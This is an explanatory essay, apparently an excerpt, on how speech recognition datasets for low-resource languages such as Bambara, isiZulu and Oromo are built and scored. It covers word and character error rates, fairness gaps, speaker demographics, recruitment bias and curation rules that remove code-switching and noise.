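# Representativeness in speech datasets for low-resource languages: speakers, everyday speech and the effects of curation rules

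## How does a machine learn to transcribe a language from recordings?

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a computer converts recorded speech into text. Systems that do this, called speech recognisers, run dictation software, captions and voice assistants. They may matter most to people who speak their main language every day but seldom write it, because typing is a poor option for them. Recognisers learn from examples, and for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages the examples come from a handful of datasets, if any exist. Dataset makers choose whom to record, what to ask for and which recordings to discard. Roughly, a dataset is representative when its speakers resemble the people who will use the recogniser and talk the way those people do.

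### What a speech dataset contains

A speech dataset is a collection of short audio segments, each with a transcript and, usually, a few details about the speaker, such as age group, gender and region. The largest open dataset for Bambara, a language of Mali, is a typical modern example. Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues recorded 612 hours of talk from 512 people for it (*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, 2025). Software then extracted the stretches of speech, leaving 423 hours in segments that average about two seconds. Human transcribers have corrected the text for 159 of those hours, and the rest has only machine-made transcripts.

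Before training a model, engineers set part of the data aside as a test set. The Bambara team trained on 98 hours and tested on 3. The test score estimates how well the model will transcribe speech that was not in its training data. The two parts should not share speakers, because a model tends to transcribe a voice more accurately if it has trained on that voice. *The People's Speech* (2021), a large English dataset, was released without a test set because its creators could not rule out shared speakers or duplicate uploads, either of which would have made the test artificially easy.

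The same sentence can also appear in more than one part of a dataset. In *Neyshekar* (2026), a corpus of Persian read aloud, 63.8% of the test clips repeat a sentence from the training data, so the release includes an extra test set of 777 clips with sentences that are not in the training data.

Testing a system only on speakers left out of its training can give unreliable scores when the dataset is very small. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, tried ten ways of dividing the data for five languages with minimal resources. Scores varied greatly depending on which speaker they held out, and they concluded that random splits, which can put the same speaker in both the training and test data, can give steadier estimates when there are only a few speakers.

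### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A common approach for languages with little data has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses audio without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, a widely used method, a neural network divides the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows that start 20 milliseconds apart. The training procedure hides random stretches of ten windows. For each hidden window, the network has to pick the true sound from a set that also contains 100 decoys from the same recording. To improve, it must learn regularities, such as which sounds tend to follow which.

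Pretraining doesn't require transcripts, so it can use enormous amounts of speech. Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, pretrained Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech model (MMS) on about 491,000 hours of speech in 1,406 languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, pretrained its successor on 4.3 million hours.

The second stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of audio with transcripts, often in a single language. Engineers add an output layer with one slot for each character in the transcripts. In the design that MMS uses, the network then emits one character, or a blank, for every time step. A fixed rule merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the word "dinner" as an example. A string such as d-i-i-n-blank-n-e-r-r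 collapses to the right spelling because the blank keeps the two n's apart. Training adjusts the network until the correct transcript becomes the most probable result.

OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, without the audio-only stage. An early version was trained on 680,000 hours of speech paired with text, most of it English. Whisper's decoder writes a transcript piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Whisper can also be fine-tuned. In *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the training data totalled 7,412 hours in 51 African languages, pooled from 110 subsets of public datasets.

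What a model can write depends on its training data. One of the Bambara models can output only 38 characters: the 30 letters of the Bambara alphabet, five accented French vowels, the space, the hyphen and the apostrophe. The limit on words is less strict. A model that spells letter by letter can write a word that was absent from its training data, provided the word follows spelling patterns that were present. A French word in a Bambara sentence does not follow them, and if transcribers have replaced such words with a tag, as they did in this dataset, the model learns to write the tag. The limit on sounds is the least strict, because pretraining on other languages supplies many of them. Even so, as Jurafsky and Martin note, recognisers do better on the dialects they trained on, and a model trained only on adults can have real difficulty with children's speech.

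### Word and character error rates

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the model's output with a reference transcript, usually one that a person has made or checked, and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of change: substitutions (S), where the model wrote a different word; deletions (D), where it left a word out; and insertions (I), where it added one. With N words in the reference,

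WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Take a reference of nine words, "she sold two goats at the market this morning", and an output with one error of each kind:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | she | sold | two | goats | at | the | market | this | – | morning |
| Output | she | sold | too | goats | at | – | market | this | very | morning |
| Error | | | S | | | D | | | I | |

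That makes three errors over nine words, a WER of 33.3%.

The WER can exceed 100%, because insertions count as errors while N stays fixed. If someone says "thank you" and the model writes "thank you thank you thank you", four insertions over two words give a WER of 200%. Whisper is known for such loops, and they appear in the comparison of three pretrained models in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (Muchai, Chege and colleagues, 2026).

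The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters in place of words. The reference above has 45 characters, counting spaces. The output changes one letter, drops four characters ("the" and a space) and adds five ("very" and a space), so the CER is 10/45, or 22.2%. CER penalizes differences in word boundaries less than WER does, which helps where those boundaries are uncertain. *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (Thennal D K, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which writing the Māori word "rorohiko" as two words gives a five-word sentence a WER of 40% and a CER of 4.2%. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Belay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies and found that most researchers use WER and very few use CER.

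Scorers usually normalise the two texts first, which means rewriting them in a common form. In English, this can include writing "$100" as words and removing "uh" and "um", so leaving out hesitations may not worsen a model's score.

### Two ways to measure a gap

A fairness audit compares error rates between groups of speakers, and there are two common ways to express the difference. The absolute gap subtracts the lower rate from the higher. The relative gap divides the higher by the lower. (Some authors divide the difference by the lower rate instead, which gives the same ranking.)

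Absolute and relative gaps can rank recognisers differently. Suppose one recogniser has a WER of 4% for younger speakers and 8% for older ones, and another has 40% and 50%. The absolute gaps are 4 and 10 percentage points, so the second recogniser looks less fair. The relative gaps, calculated by dividing the older speakers' WER by the younger speakers', are 2.0 and 1.25, so the first recogniser looks less fair on that measure.

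*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), an audit of English recognisers, uses the ratio of error rates because doubling every error rate leaves it unchanged. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists several measures, including the largest gap between any two groups. Research on health inequality shows that absolute and relative measures can give opposite results. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* compares 16 measures across 92 countries. In absolute terms, regional inequality was larger for vaccination coverage than for the share of children without a first dose, but in relative terms it was smaller. Ratios also vary widely when the denominator is small.

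For languages with little data, by contrast, error rates are often high for every group, which keeps the ratio low. If the best-served group has a WER of 40%, another group's WER would have to exceed 100% for the ratio to exceed 2.5. An audit that reports both groups' error rates lets readers calculate either the absolute or the relative gap.

### How much speech, and of what kind

The first hours of fine-tuning data reduce transcription errors the most. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), the pretrained model XLS-R had a word error rate (WER) of 38.6% on Afrikaans after one hour of fine-tuning data and 2.8% after fifty. Error rates fell at different speeds for other languages and models.

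Adding more recordings can help much less once a model has trained on many hours. Muchai and colleagues fine-tuned MMS on six African languages and found that going from 150 to 450 hours lowered its character error rate (CER) by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The same increase lowered the CER of Phi-4, a Microsoft model that combines speech with a large language model, by an average of 4.4 points, but that change was not statistically significant, and Phi-4 got worse at Swahili. Because the study covered only six languages, with one training run per setting, 150 hours is at best a rough estimate of where gains start to shrink.

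The content of the recordings may matter more than the number of hours. The same team took models trained on 200 hours of general Kikuyu speech and added 38 hours of speech about farming. On farming recordings from a separate source, Whisper's CER fell by up to 70%. MMS's CER fell from 33% to 21% on recordings from the same source as the added data, but rose from 32% to 56% on the separate source. The experiment had no control with 38 extra hours of general speech, but the flat curves make quantity alone an unlikely explanation.

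Subject matter is one way in which recordings differ. How the speech came about is another, and three kinds are worth keeping apart.

In read speech, the speaker reads a given text aloud. In prompted spontaneous speech, the speaker answers a question or describes a picture in their own words. For the Omnilingual project, Keren and colleagues supplied more than 1,500 such questions and let speakers move away from the topic. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by discussing the nesting habits of local species. Everyday speech is talk that would happen without a recording project, at home, in the market or on the phone. People switch languages mid-sentence, use slang, hesitate and talk over each other, often with a lot of background noise.

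There are no sharp borders between read, prompted and everyday speech. Switchboard, a classic English dataset of prompted telephone calls between strangers, falls between one person answering questions into an app and a family talking over dinner. For English systems of around 2023–24, Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 5.8% on Switchboard, 11% on calls between family members and 25.5% on dinner parties. Microphones and rooms also differ between these recordings, so the way people talk doesn't explain the whole rise. It probably explains some of it, since they note that people talk more slowly and clearly when reading without an audience or speaking to a machine.

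### Many speakers, few writers

A low-resource language has little transcribed speech or digital text, however many people speak it. The label is a matter of degree, and researchers differ on whether it fits Swahili, which has over 100 million speakers. Mutisya and Mugane (2026) count Swahili as low-resource in *Continued Pretraining for Low-Resource Swahili ASR*, while Muchai and colleagues, who compare it with Maasai and Kalenjin, call it mid-resource.

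A further difficulty with predominantly oral languages is that their speakers seldom write them. Bambara has more than 15 million speakers, including second-language speakers, and a fairly stable spelling. But schools in Mali teach in French, and few people can write Bambara with ease. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, place it in the middle of three levels of literacy. Languages with many readers and writers, such as Swahili and Yoruba, rank higher. Most African languages that have a writing system rank lower, with almost no readers.

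The same study measured how much labour this takes. Ten Bambara transcribers, working at home, needed 36 hours of labour to correct machine drafts for each hour of audio, and three of them needed about 30 under observation in a lab. Professional transcription of English typically takes three to six hours. All nine transcribers who answered a survey had been to university, and six of them had studied Bambara for less than three years. The team later reduced the labour to 17 hours per hour of audio by using better drafts from a newer model.

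Read speech avoids most of this work because the text exists before the recording. But it requires speakers who can read the language, so using it largely determines who is recorded. For Bambara, the people who can read the language are a small and unusually educated group.

### Where the recordings come from

Bible readings gave many languages their first usable data. Pratap and colleagues matched recordings of the New Testament to the printed text and obtained 44,700 hours in 1,107 languages. Almost every recording has a single reader, often a man, and for 38% of the languages the only version has background music. With one voice per language, the team could not use different speakers for training and testing, so it split the data by book and kept the Gospel of John for testing. Models trained on ten hours of Bible reading had an average character error rate of 12.2% across 18 languages,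 against 9.3% for models trained on ten hours from many volunteers. That is a modest increase in errors for data limited to one voice and one book, but the test also used read sentences, so it does not show how well the models transcribe conversation.

The volunteers in that comparison came from Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's crowdsourcing project. Contributors record themselves reading sentences, many of them from Wikipedia, and other contributors check the recordings. Jurafsky and Martin report that the dataset has 33,150 hours of speech in 133 languages. The project has since begun to collect spontaneous speech.

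In field recording, collectors go to the speakers instead. The Bambara team trained facilitators, who took an app to the participants and asked them questions aloud, so no participant had to read. Its work is part of African Next Voices, which aims to collect more than 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. The Omnilingual project aimed for only ten speakers and ten hours per language, but gathered 3,350 hours of training data across 348 languages.

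Radio, television and online video offer far more audio, usually without transcripts. One collection of Kinyarwanda from YouTube runs to over 22,000 hours, much of it unlabelled, according to Imam and colleagues. Broadcasts also lean towards formal speech. Read speech still dominates the 74 African datasets that Imam and colleagues review. Of the 57 datasets with a stated size, 18 hold less than ten hours.

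## What makes a speech dataset representative, and who is recorded?

A figure such as 500 hours measures how much speech a dataset contains, but not whose speech it is or what the talk is like. Judging whether the dataset is representative requires first deciding what it should resemble, and there are at least three candidates.

The designers of a telephone service that answers farmers' questions in Bambara might want a dataset that resembles all speakers of Bambara, including schoolchildren in Bamako and people who learned it as a second language, or one that resembles the future callers, who are mostly rural adults. Or they might care most about covering the range of speech the service will receive, including hurried questions on a cheap phone, with French names for pesticides and a motorbike going past. A dataset can meet one of these aims and fail another. It could match the census of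 Bambara speakers perfectly but contain no sentence like the ones callers will say, or it could consist of lifelike phone calls made only by young men in Bamako.

### The account from corpus linguistics

Linguists met this problem when they began to build corpora, large collections of text for studying how people use a language. Douglas Biber's paper *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993) is a common starting point. For Biber, a sample is representative to the extent that it includes "the full range of variability in a population". That variability is both situational and linguistic. The sample should cover the kinds of text that exist, which for speech would mean phone calls, sermons, haggling, gossip and so on. It should also let researchers see how often particular features of the language occur, and in which kinds of text. Linguistic coverage depends on situational coverage, since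 a corpus with no family conversations will not have interruptions and half-finished sentences in anything like their real proportions.

Biber also insisted that corpus builders define the population before collecting data, because otherwise nobody can check the sample against it. His example is the Brown corpus, whose population was all English texts printed in the United States in 1961, divided into fifteen categories. Its compilers drew their texts from a sampling frame, a list from which one can draw at random, made up of the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island.

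A census comes fairly close to a sampling frame for speakers, but nothing comparable exists for what they say, because no library catalogues conversations and people produce new ones all the time. That may be one reason why dataset makers check speakers' gender and age more often than the kind of talk they record.

*Corpus representativeness and balance*, a university teaching text, pairs Biber's paper with a more sceptical 1992 paper by Atkins, Clear and Ostler. They thought that standard sampling theory hardly applied to language, because it is often impossible to define the limits of the population, there is no obvious unit to sample (words, sentences or whole texts), and a critic can always find some feature that the sample lacks. They advised distinguishing the language that people receive from the language that they produce. Millions of people receive the language of a few writers and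 broadcasters. Almost everyone produces private conversation, though only a handful of people hear it, so they argued that it deserves a significant place in any general corpus.

A speech recognition dataset should surely represent what people say rather than what they hear on the radio, because a recogniser has to transcribe its users' speech. But broadcasts are much easier to obtain than private conversations.

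Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, called representativeness an unsteady but unavoidable notion. Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022), in the introduction to *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, make it more definite by tying it to a purpose. They define a corpus as representative to the extent that it supports accurate generalisations about the patterns typical of some domain of language use. They keep both of Biber's conditions, as "domain considerations" and "distribution considerations", but make them relative to the research goal. A later chapter explains that, in practice, the builder describes the domain first and then specifies which texts could go into the corpus.

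In speech recognition, representativeness depends on the intended use, so the same recordings can be representative for one product and unrepresentative for another. A set of prompted answers from farmers might serve the telephone service well but be a poor basis for captioning television debates. Biber also recommended building a corpus in cycles, by collecting a pilot sample, measuring how much it varies, and revising the design before collecting more. A speech project could do the same by recording a few dozen people, counting how often they switch languages or talk over each other, and then deciding how many speakers and situations it needs.

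### Proportional samples and equal quotas

Biber favoured stratified sampling, in which the builder divides the population into groups and samples at random within each. Differences between groups tend to be larger than differences within them, so including every group usually covers more of the variety than sampling at random from the whole population. The builder still has to decide how many people to take from each group.

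In a proportional sample, every group has the same share as in the population. With equal quotas, the builder takes the same number from each group, however small the group is. Suppose that a tenth of a language's speakers are over 60, and that a recogniser has a WER of 40% for them and 20% for everyone else. If everyone talks equally much, the average over all speakers is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22%

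A proportional test set of 100 people would give roughly this figure, but its estimate for older speakers would come from only ten people. With equal quotas, 50 of the 100 would be over 60. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, the estimate for older speakers would be a little over twice as precise (√5 ≈ 2.2). The unweighted average would be 30%, which is wrong for the population as a whole, but anyone who knows the true shares can weight the two groups to get back to 22%.

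Proportional samples are good for estimating how well a system works overall, while equal quotas are good for comparing groups. In training data, quotas also guarantee the model some examples of each kind of voice. The number of examples it needs depends on the model and cannot be worked out from census data.

Quotas that combine several traits quickly require many speakers. *Sagalee* (2025), a 100-hour dataset of Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, has recordings from 283 people. They chose their dialect from a list of eight areas according to where they were born, since most people have no agreed names for the dialects. Two genders, five age bands and eight dialect areas make 80 combinations, so even an equal spread would put fewer than four people in each. The Omnilingual project's target of ten speakers per language would allow one man and one woman in each of five age bands, with nobody left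 to represent a second dialect.

Dataset builders have to choose which groups of speakers to distinguish, and it makes sense to choose groups whose speech is likely to differ. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) criticizes Fair-speech, an English dataset of 593 paid speakers, on these grounds. Its age categories split middle-aged adults into several groups whose speech probably differs little. It lacks children and old people, the two age groups for which there is a phonetic reason to expect different error rates.

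### Speakers, hours and clips

A dataset's make-up also depends on whether one counts speakers, recording time or clips. Suppose two people each talk for 1,000 seconds, one in 100 ten-second answers and the other in ten 100-second answers. Each person accounts for half of the speakers and half of the recording time, but the first accounts for 91% of the clips.

The number of speakers in a dataset limits how many different voices a model can learn from and how reliable comparisons between groups can be. Hours of recordings are a fair measure of how much training material each group supplies. Clips are mostly a unit of storage, but they are easy to count, and dataset makers often publish demographic figures by number of clips.

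A small example is Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) release for Wadiyara Koli, a language of Sindh in Pakistan. Its 11,759 clips amount to only 11 hours of speech from 22 people, who read from a set of 2,079 sentences. On average, each person made more than 500 recordings and each sentence appears five or six times.

Swivuriso, the South African part of African Next Voices, is about 270 times larger and has the same problem with units. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports clip counts by gender and age for seven languages, along with the number of speakers and hours. The percentages and hours per speaker below are calculated from these figures.

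| Language | Speakers | Hours | Hours per speaker | Clips | Clips from women | Clips from ages 18–29 | Clips from ages 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 482 | 503 | 1.0 | 59,115 | 57% | 56% | 715 |
| isiXhosa | 485 | 504 | 1.0 | 73,665 | 61% | 52% | 431 |
| Sesotho | 480 | 504 | 1.0 | 78,113 | 55% | 64% | 0 |
| Setswana | 487 | 502 | 1.0 | 99,527 | 70% | 68% | 0 |
| Xitsonga | 198 | 500 | 2.5 | 79,107 | 54% | 76% | 353 |
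| Tshivenda | 104 | 251 | 2.4 | 42,402 | 57% | 80% | 296 |
| isiNdebele | 104 | 252 | 2.4 | 51,262 | 79% | 71% | 0 |

IsiZulu and Setswana have the same amount of speech from almost the same number of people, but Setswana has two-thirds more clips because its clips average 18 seconds, while isiZulu's average 31. Xitsonga has as many hours of speech from well under half as many speakers. According to the paper, the norm is about an hour of audio per participant, but this holds for only four of the seven languages.

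In isiZulu, 33,167 of the 59,115 clips come from people aged 18 to 29, and 715 (1.2%) come from people aged 60 or over. If those 715 clips are of average length, they total about six hours. At an hour per person, that would be about six of the 482 speakers. The public test set for isiZulu has 25 speakers. If the team drew them at random, there was a chance of nearly three in four that none of the six older speakers was included, and the test score would then not measure performance on older voices. By the same arithmetic, the 296 Tshivenda clips from older speakers may all come from one person.

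Women recorded about 70% of the Setswana clips, and nobody aged 60 or over recorded any. IsiNdebele is more lopsided, with 79% of its clips from women and none from anyone over 49. These percentages are shares of clips, not of speakers or talking time. If the women who recorded Setswana gave shorter answers than the men, their share of the hours would be below 70%. The zeros in the table would be the same whether counted in clips, speakers or hours.

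### What reviews of documentation have found

Swivuriso is better documented than most speech datasets. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest review of speech datasets on this point. Fewer than 10% of the datasets it covered were balanced on gender and age. Only 3% included non-binary speakers, and young children were among the groups that were systematically scarce.

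They searched three online repositories, Papers with Code, Hugging Face and OpenSLR, for datasets with the word "speech" in them and got 432 results. Removing duplicates and misfiled entries left 220. They drew 100 of these at random and coded each one for about two dozen features, including languages, recording conditions and consent. They also coded gender, age and balance, so the 10% figure most likely rests on these 100 datasets. If so, it is a rough estimate, because ten hits in a random sample of 100 are compatible with a true share from about 5% to 18%.

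There are other reasons not to rely on the exact number. The review searched repositories that serve machine-learning researchers, so it would miss collections that linguists keep in their own archives. Its description of the coding scheme gives no threshold for "balanced". A dataset without any gender or age labels can hardly count as balanced, so the remaining 90% presumably includes both unbalanced datasets and undocumented ones. These problems would not change the general finding that few datasets are balanced on both gender and age.

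Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues asked for disclosure, not for every dataset to be balanced. They warned that requiring demographic parity everywhere would most burden people collecting data for minority languages, where every hour of recording takes a great deal of work. When they tried to fill in their own questionnaire for five well-known datasets, they could not answer all of it from what the creators had published. The information that did exist often did not match across datasets. Accent labels pooled from Common Voice, VoxPopuli and LibriSpeech, for example, would mix three definitions. Common Voice let speakers describe their accents in their own words; VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, used country of origin; and LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobooks, used the accuracy of a standard-English recogniser to decide whether a passage was accented.

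Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, reached a similar view from the perspective of dataset users. They interviewed 13 people who work with voice data and examined the documentation of nine datasets, chosen to differ in purpose and origin. They called current documentation practice "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate". One interviewee described searching through a corpus to find out who was in it, and sometimes finding nothing. The study was small and exploratory, and 19 of the 32 people they approached declined, so it is better evidence of which problems occur than of how common they are.

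*Arab Voices* (2026), a newer review of Arabic datasets, reports that 16 of 28 dataset papers gave any information on gender and that only six datasets included speakers' ages. In seven datasets, one gender supplied more than 80% of the recorded time. In the datasets that included ages, the vast majority of speakers were under 40. The review's gender figure is easier to interpret than the 10% for all languages because it measures recorded time and uses a stated cut-off, but it covers only Arabic and should not be applied to other languages. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (2026), an audit of 39 datasets for detecting synthetic voices, also describes missing demographic details as a continuing problem.

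*Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026), an audit of gender labels, checks whether speakers supplied the label themselves and whether they could use their own words or had to choose from a list. Self-description helps prevent mislabelling, which is unpleasant for speakers and would spoil any comparison of error rates between groups. But Common Voice relies on self-declared age and gender, which volunteers can leave blank. According to *Pashto Common Voice* (2026), 98% of the speakers in the Pashto release gave no gender, so the dataset could be evenly split or almost entirely male. More of them gave their age, and 37% of the speakers are in their twenties.

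### Balanced on gender, young on age

When datasets report speakers' gender and age, the gender split is often close to even, but ages are seldom evenly spread. The Oromo dataset has 150 men and 133 women, with an average age of 24. The largest example is *VAANI* (2026), which recorded 158,441 speakers across India. Women make up 52.8% of them and men 47.2%, but 61.2% of the speakers are between 20 and 30, and only 0.15% are over 70.

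At that scale, even 0.15% is nearly 240 people, which is more than the total number of speakers in many datasets. A researcher could compare error rates by age across the whole collection, using these speakers and an equal number from each younger band, although they would be thinly spread over its many languages. In a 500-speaker dataset, the same share would be one person at most. A low percentage is therefore a bigger problem in a small dataset, and most datasets for low-resource languages are small.

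Some collections also have a gender imbalance. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested recognisers on a corpus of mixed English and Yoruba in which 6,969 clips (85%) come from women and 1,212 from men. The number of men among the 100 speakers is unclear from these counts, because a few men could have recorded many clips each. Okocha and Grant list the skew as a limitation, although they found similar error rates for men and women.

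The Bambara part of African Next Voices is also unbalanced by gender. Diarra and colleagues attribute this to "cultural and security constraints at the time of collection". They don't elaborate, but insecurity can prevent facilitators from travelling to participants, and in some places custom may limit who can record with a stranger. If that is what happened, better planning could have corrected only part of the imbalance.

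The Bambara dataset's speakers, by contrast, were deliberately drawn from a limited area: Bamako and places in southern Mali up to 300 km away. The team wanted to limit the variety of accents so that the data would be simpler to train on. It was unusually explicit about what it left out on purpose, writing that a truly representative dataset would include regional accents and code-switching.

Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe "aiming for gender and age balance" across the 5,021 contributors to WAXAL, a Google-led collection with transcribed speech in 19 African languages. They do not define balance, which could mean equal numbers in each group or the same shares as in the population. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for gender, but equal numbers in every age band would give older people several times their share of most African populations. The project set out to record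 each speaker's age bracket, gender, language and recording environment, but not dialect. The team acknowledges that it may not have captured the full range of dialects, and without dialect labels users will find it hard to measure any shortfall.

### How recruitment selects speakers

The skew towards young speakers is probably an unintended result of several practical steps combined, which are unusually well described for Swivuriso. Marivate and colleagues recruited through targeted digital campaigns, community outreach and partnerships with universities. Applicants took a short voice test of their language skills and went through an identity check with facial verification, which the team had introduced to prevent fraud. Those accepted signed a contract and recorded through a purpose-built platform, mostly at home, if the room was quiet enough and the equipment good enough.

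Each step has a good reason, but each also makes some people less likely to take part. Digital campaigns reach people who are online. Universities supply students, who are young and can read. Identity checks exclude people without the right documents, and noise checks at home exclude people in crowded houses or beside busy roads. Two-thirds of all clips in Swivuriso come from people under 30, as one would expect from this process. The process can't be confirmed as the cause, because the team did not publish how many people of each age applied or dropped out at each stage.

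Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues make the general point that crowdsourcing favours people who have better internet access and can easily use a complicated interface. They also cite research that links noisier surroundings to poverty, unemployment and less education. If that pattern holds where a project recruits, rejecting recordings for background noise will tend to exclude poorer speakers.

Read speech excludes people who cannot read. Projects that use pictures or spoken questions avoid this, but schooling can still shape the sample through how people hear about the work. In *VAANI*, 87% of the speakers had passed at least the tenth-grade examination, and a third were graduates. The Bambara team's facilitators went to the participants, but its sample was selective in a different way, as many speakers were experts in a field such as health, farming or art. They are good sources of vocabulary,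 but may be more practised at explaining things than the average caller to a helpline.

These filters make some absences predictable. Children, for example, are missing almost by design. Swivuriso's youngest age group starts at 18, and practically everyone in *VAANI* falls into its age bands, which start at 20. Adults can consent for themselves, but recording children requires their parents' permission and prompts that suit them. Some projects do record children, as one Icelandic speech dataset does, but it takes a separate effort.

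Older people are missing for several of the reasons above. They spend less time online, have no link to a university and, in many countries, spent fewer years at school. Even a sample that matched the general population would contain too few older speakers for a product aimed at them.

Rural speakers are harder to count. Marivate and colleagues report holding each speaker's age range and gender, and they map the recorded hours by province, but a province contains both cities and villages. If a dataset doesn't record whether speakers live in towns or villages, rural people could be missing without anyone noticing. Digital recruitment and equipment checks probably favour people in towns. The Bambara dataset does include some speakers from villages around its main sites.

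### Natural speech as part of representativeness

Even if a project overcame these obstacles and recorded the right number of grandmothers from the right villages, the recordings might not represent how they talk if they were asked to avoid French, stay on the topic and speak clearly in a quiet room.

Diarra, Kamaté and colleagues (2025) write in *Kunnafonidilaw ka Cadeau* that discussions of whether a dataset is representative usually focus on gender and age, while projects often neglect the naturalness of spontaneous speech, "an equally important factor". They say that many guidelines minimise or forbid code-switching, background noise, slang and ungrammatical sentences, and so remove the features that mark daily conversation in many African languages. The paper's title, which means "Media's Gift", is an example of code-switching. It ends with the French word *cadeau*, as a Bambara speaker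 might well say it.

The criticism applies to the Bambara part of African Next Voices, which several of the same researchers built earlier. Its facilitators were trained to keep French to a minimum. The researchers' new dataset, Kunkado, contains 160 hours of audio from the archives of four Malian broadcasters, with the French, noise and overlapping voices left in.

In Biber's terms, the argument is sound. Gender, age and region describe the people in a population, but a corpus must also cover the situations in which they talk and the features of their speech. A dataset that matches the population but lacks those situations and features is only partly representative. The word "equally" is harder to defend. The argument includes no way to weigh a missing age group against missing code-switching, and there could be no general answer if representativeness depends on a dataset's purpose, as Egbert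 and colleagues define it. For a service whose callers constantly mix Bambara and French, leaving out the French might well do more harm than having too many young speakers. For a reading tutor used by children, who follow a text on the screen, the speakers' ages would probably matter more.

Kunkado also has a drawback that the argument does not address, which is that it has no record of who is speaking. The paper reports no number of speakers and no breakdown by gender or age. Researchers can ask volunteers their age when recording them, but usually can't do this for speakers in a radio archive. Broadcasting also gives a few hosts and guests a great deal of airtime, which is the imbalance between production and reception that Atkins, Clear and Ostler described, although listeners who phone in add other accents. Bambara now has another large dataset whose speakers are known, but it contains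 very little French, whereas Kunkado contains plenty.

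## Which curation rules keep out everyday speech, and why do projects adopt them?

The Bambara part of African Next Voices contains little French because facilitators asked speakers to avoid it and transcribers replaced much of what remained with a tag. Projects also lose other kinds of everyday speech when they choose speakers, write prompts, process the audio with software or have reviewers vote on clips. But projects are strict about different things, and some features of everyday speech survive more often than general criticism of curation suggests.

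### Choosing speakers and prompts

Some projects choose speakers partly for the way they talk, as the Bambara team did by staying in southern Mali. In *Annotated Speech Corpus for Low Resource Indian Languages*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2022) recorded ten speakers each of Awadhi, Bhojpuri, Braj and Magahi, four languages of northern India, and chose them to limit the influence of Hindi. Because many educated people in the cities have shifted to Hindi, speakers had to use the language at home and have spent most of their time in the region. Someone who speaks Magahi to a grandmother and Hindi to everyone else would probably not have qualified, though such people could well use a speech recogniser.

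*AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister project of the Bambara one, with about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages. The project set quotas for age and gender and recruited speakers in both towns and villages. It also gave priority to dialects common in formal media, such as the Dholuo used by radio stations, because more people understand them.

Prompts narrow the speech further. The Bambara facilitators had to keep people on topic. The Kenyan project capped answers at 90 seconds and advised people not to begin with phrases such as "In this photo". Kumar and colleagues had speakers translate 369 Hindi sentences, which linguists had designed to bring out a wide range of grammar, and then answer 39 questions about birth, marriage and death. Translation is not ideal for collecting speech free of Hindi influence, since people often carry over the structure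 of the original. In *Building African Voices* (2022), a speech synthesis project, the team removed or rewrote prompts that mixed dialects, while acknowledging that everyday speech in most African languages is full of borrowed words and code-switching.

Common Voice fixes every word of its scripted recordings in advance, so much of the curation happens when sentences are chosen. According to Mozilla Common Voice, sentences must be shorter than 15 words and two reviewers must accept them. The Mozilla Foundation's *clip length expansion for common voice* explains that the project has begun to relax its length limits. Volunteers worked out more detailed draft rules in *Discussion of new guidelines for uploaded sentence validation* (2019). These rules allowed slang, such as "Are ya gonna hit 'em?", but required correct spelling and grammar. Sentences also had to be in the right language, so contributors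 could not switch languages, and "Joyeux Noel" failed as an English sentence.

### Noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Nearly every project asks speakers to record in quiet conditions. Kumar and colleagues told speakers to record without fans, birdsong, barking dogs or family chatter, but this is hard in a shared house, and some of the recordings contain these sounds. For the Omnilingual project, Keren and colleagues asked contributors not to cough, clear their throats, eat or drink, and to speak neither too quickly nor too slowly.

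The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how far a voice stands out from its surroundings. With P for power,

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise)

and the result is in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful. At 15 dB the ratio is 10^1.5, so the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. Each further 10 dB multiplies the ratio by ten.

Diarra and colleagues estimated both quantities from each recording. Voice-detection software marked the stretches that contained speech, and they used the average power in the remaining stretches as the noise level. They classed an SNR of 15 dB or more as high. Of their 1,777 recordings, 1,275 (72%) reached that level, 486 fell between 5 and 15 dB, and 16 were below 5 dB. They released all of these recordings with their SNR values, so researchers can find the noisier ones.

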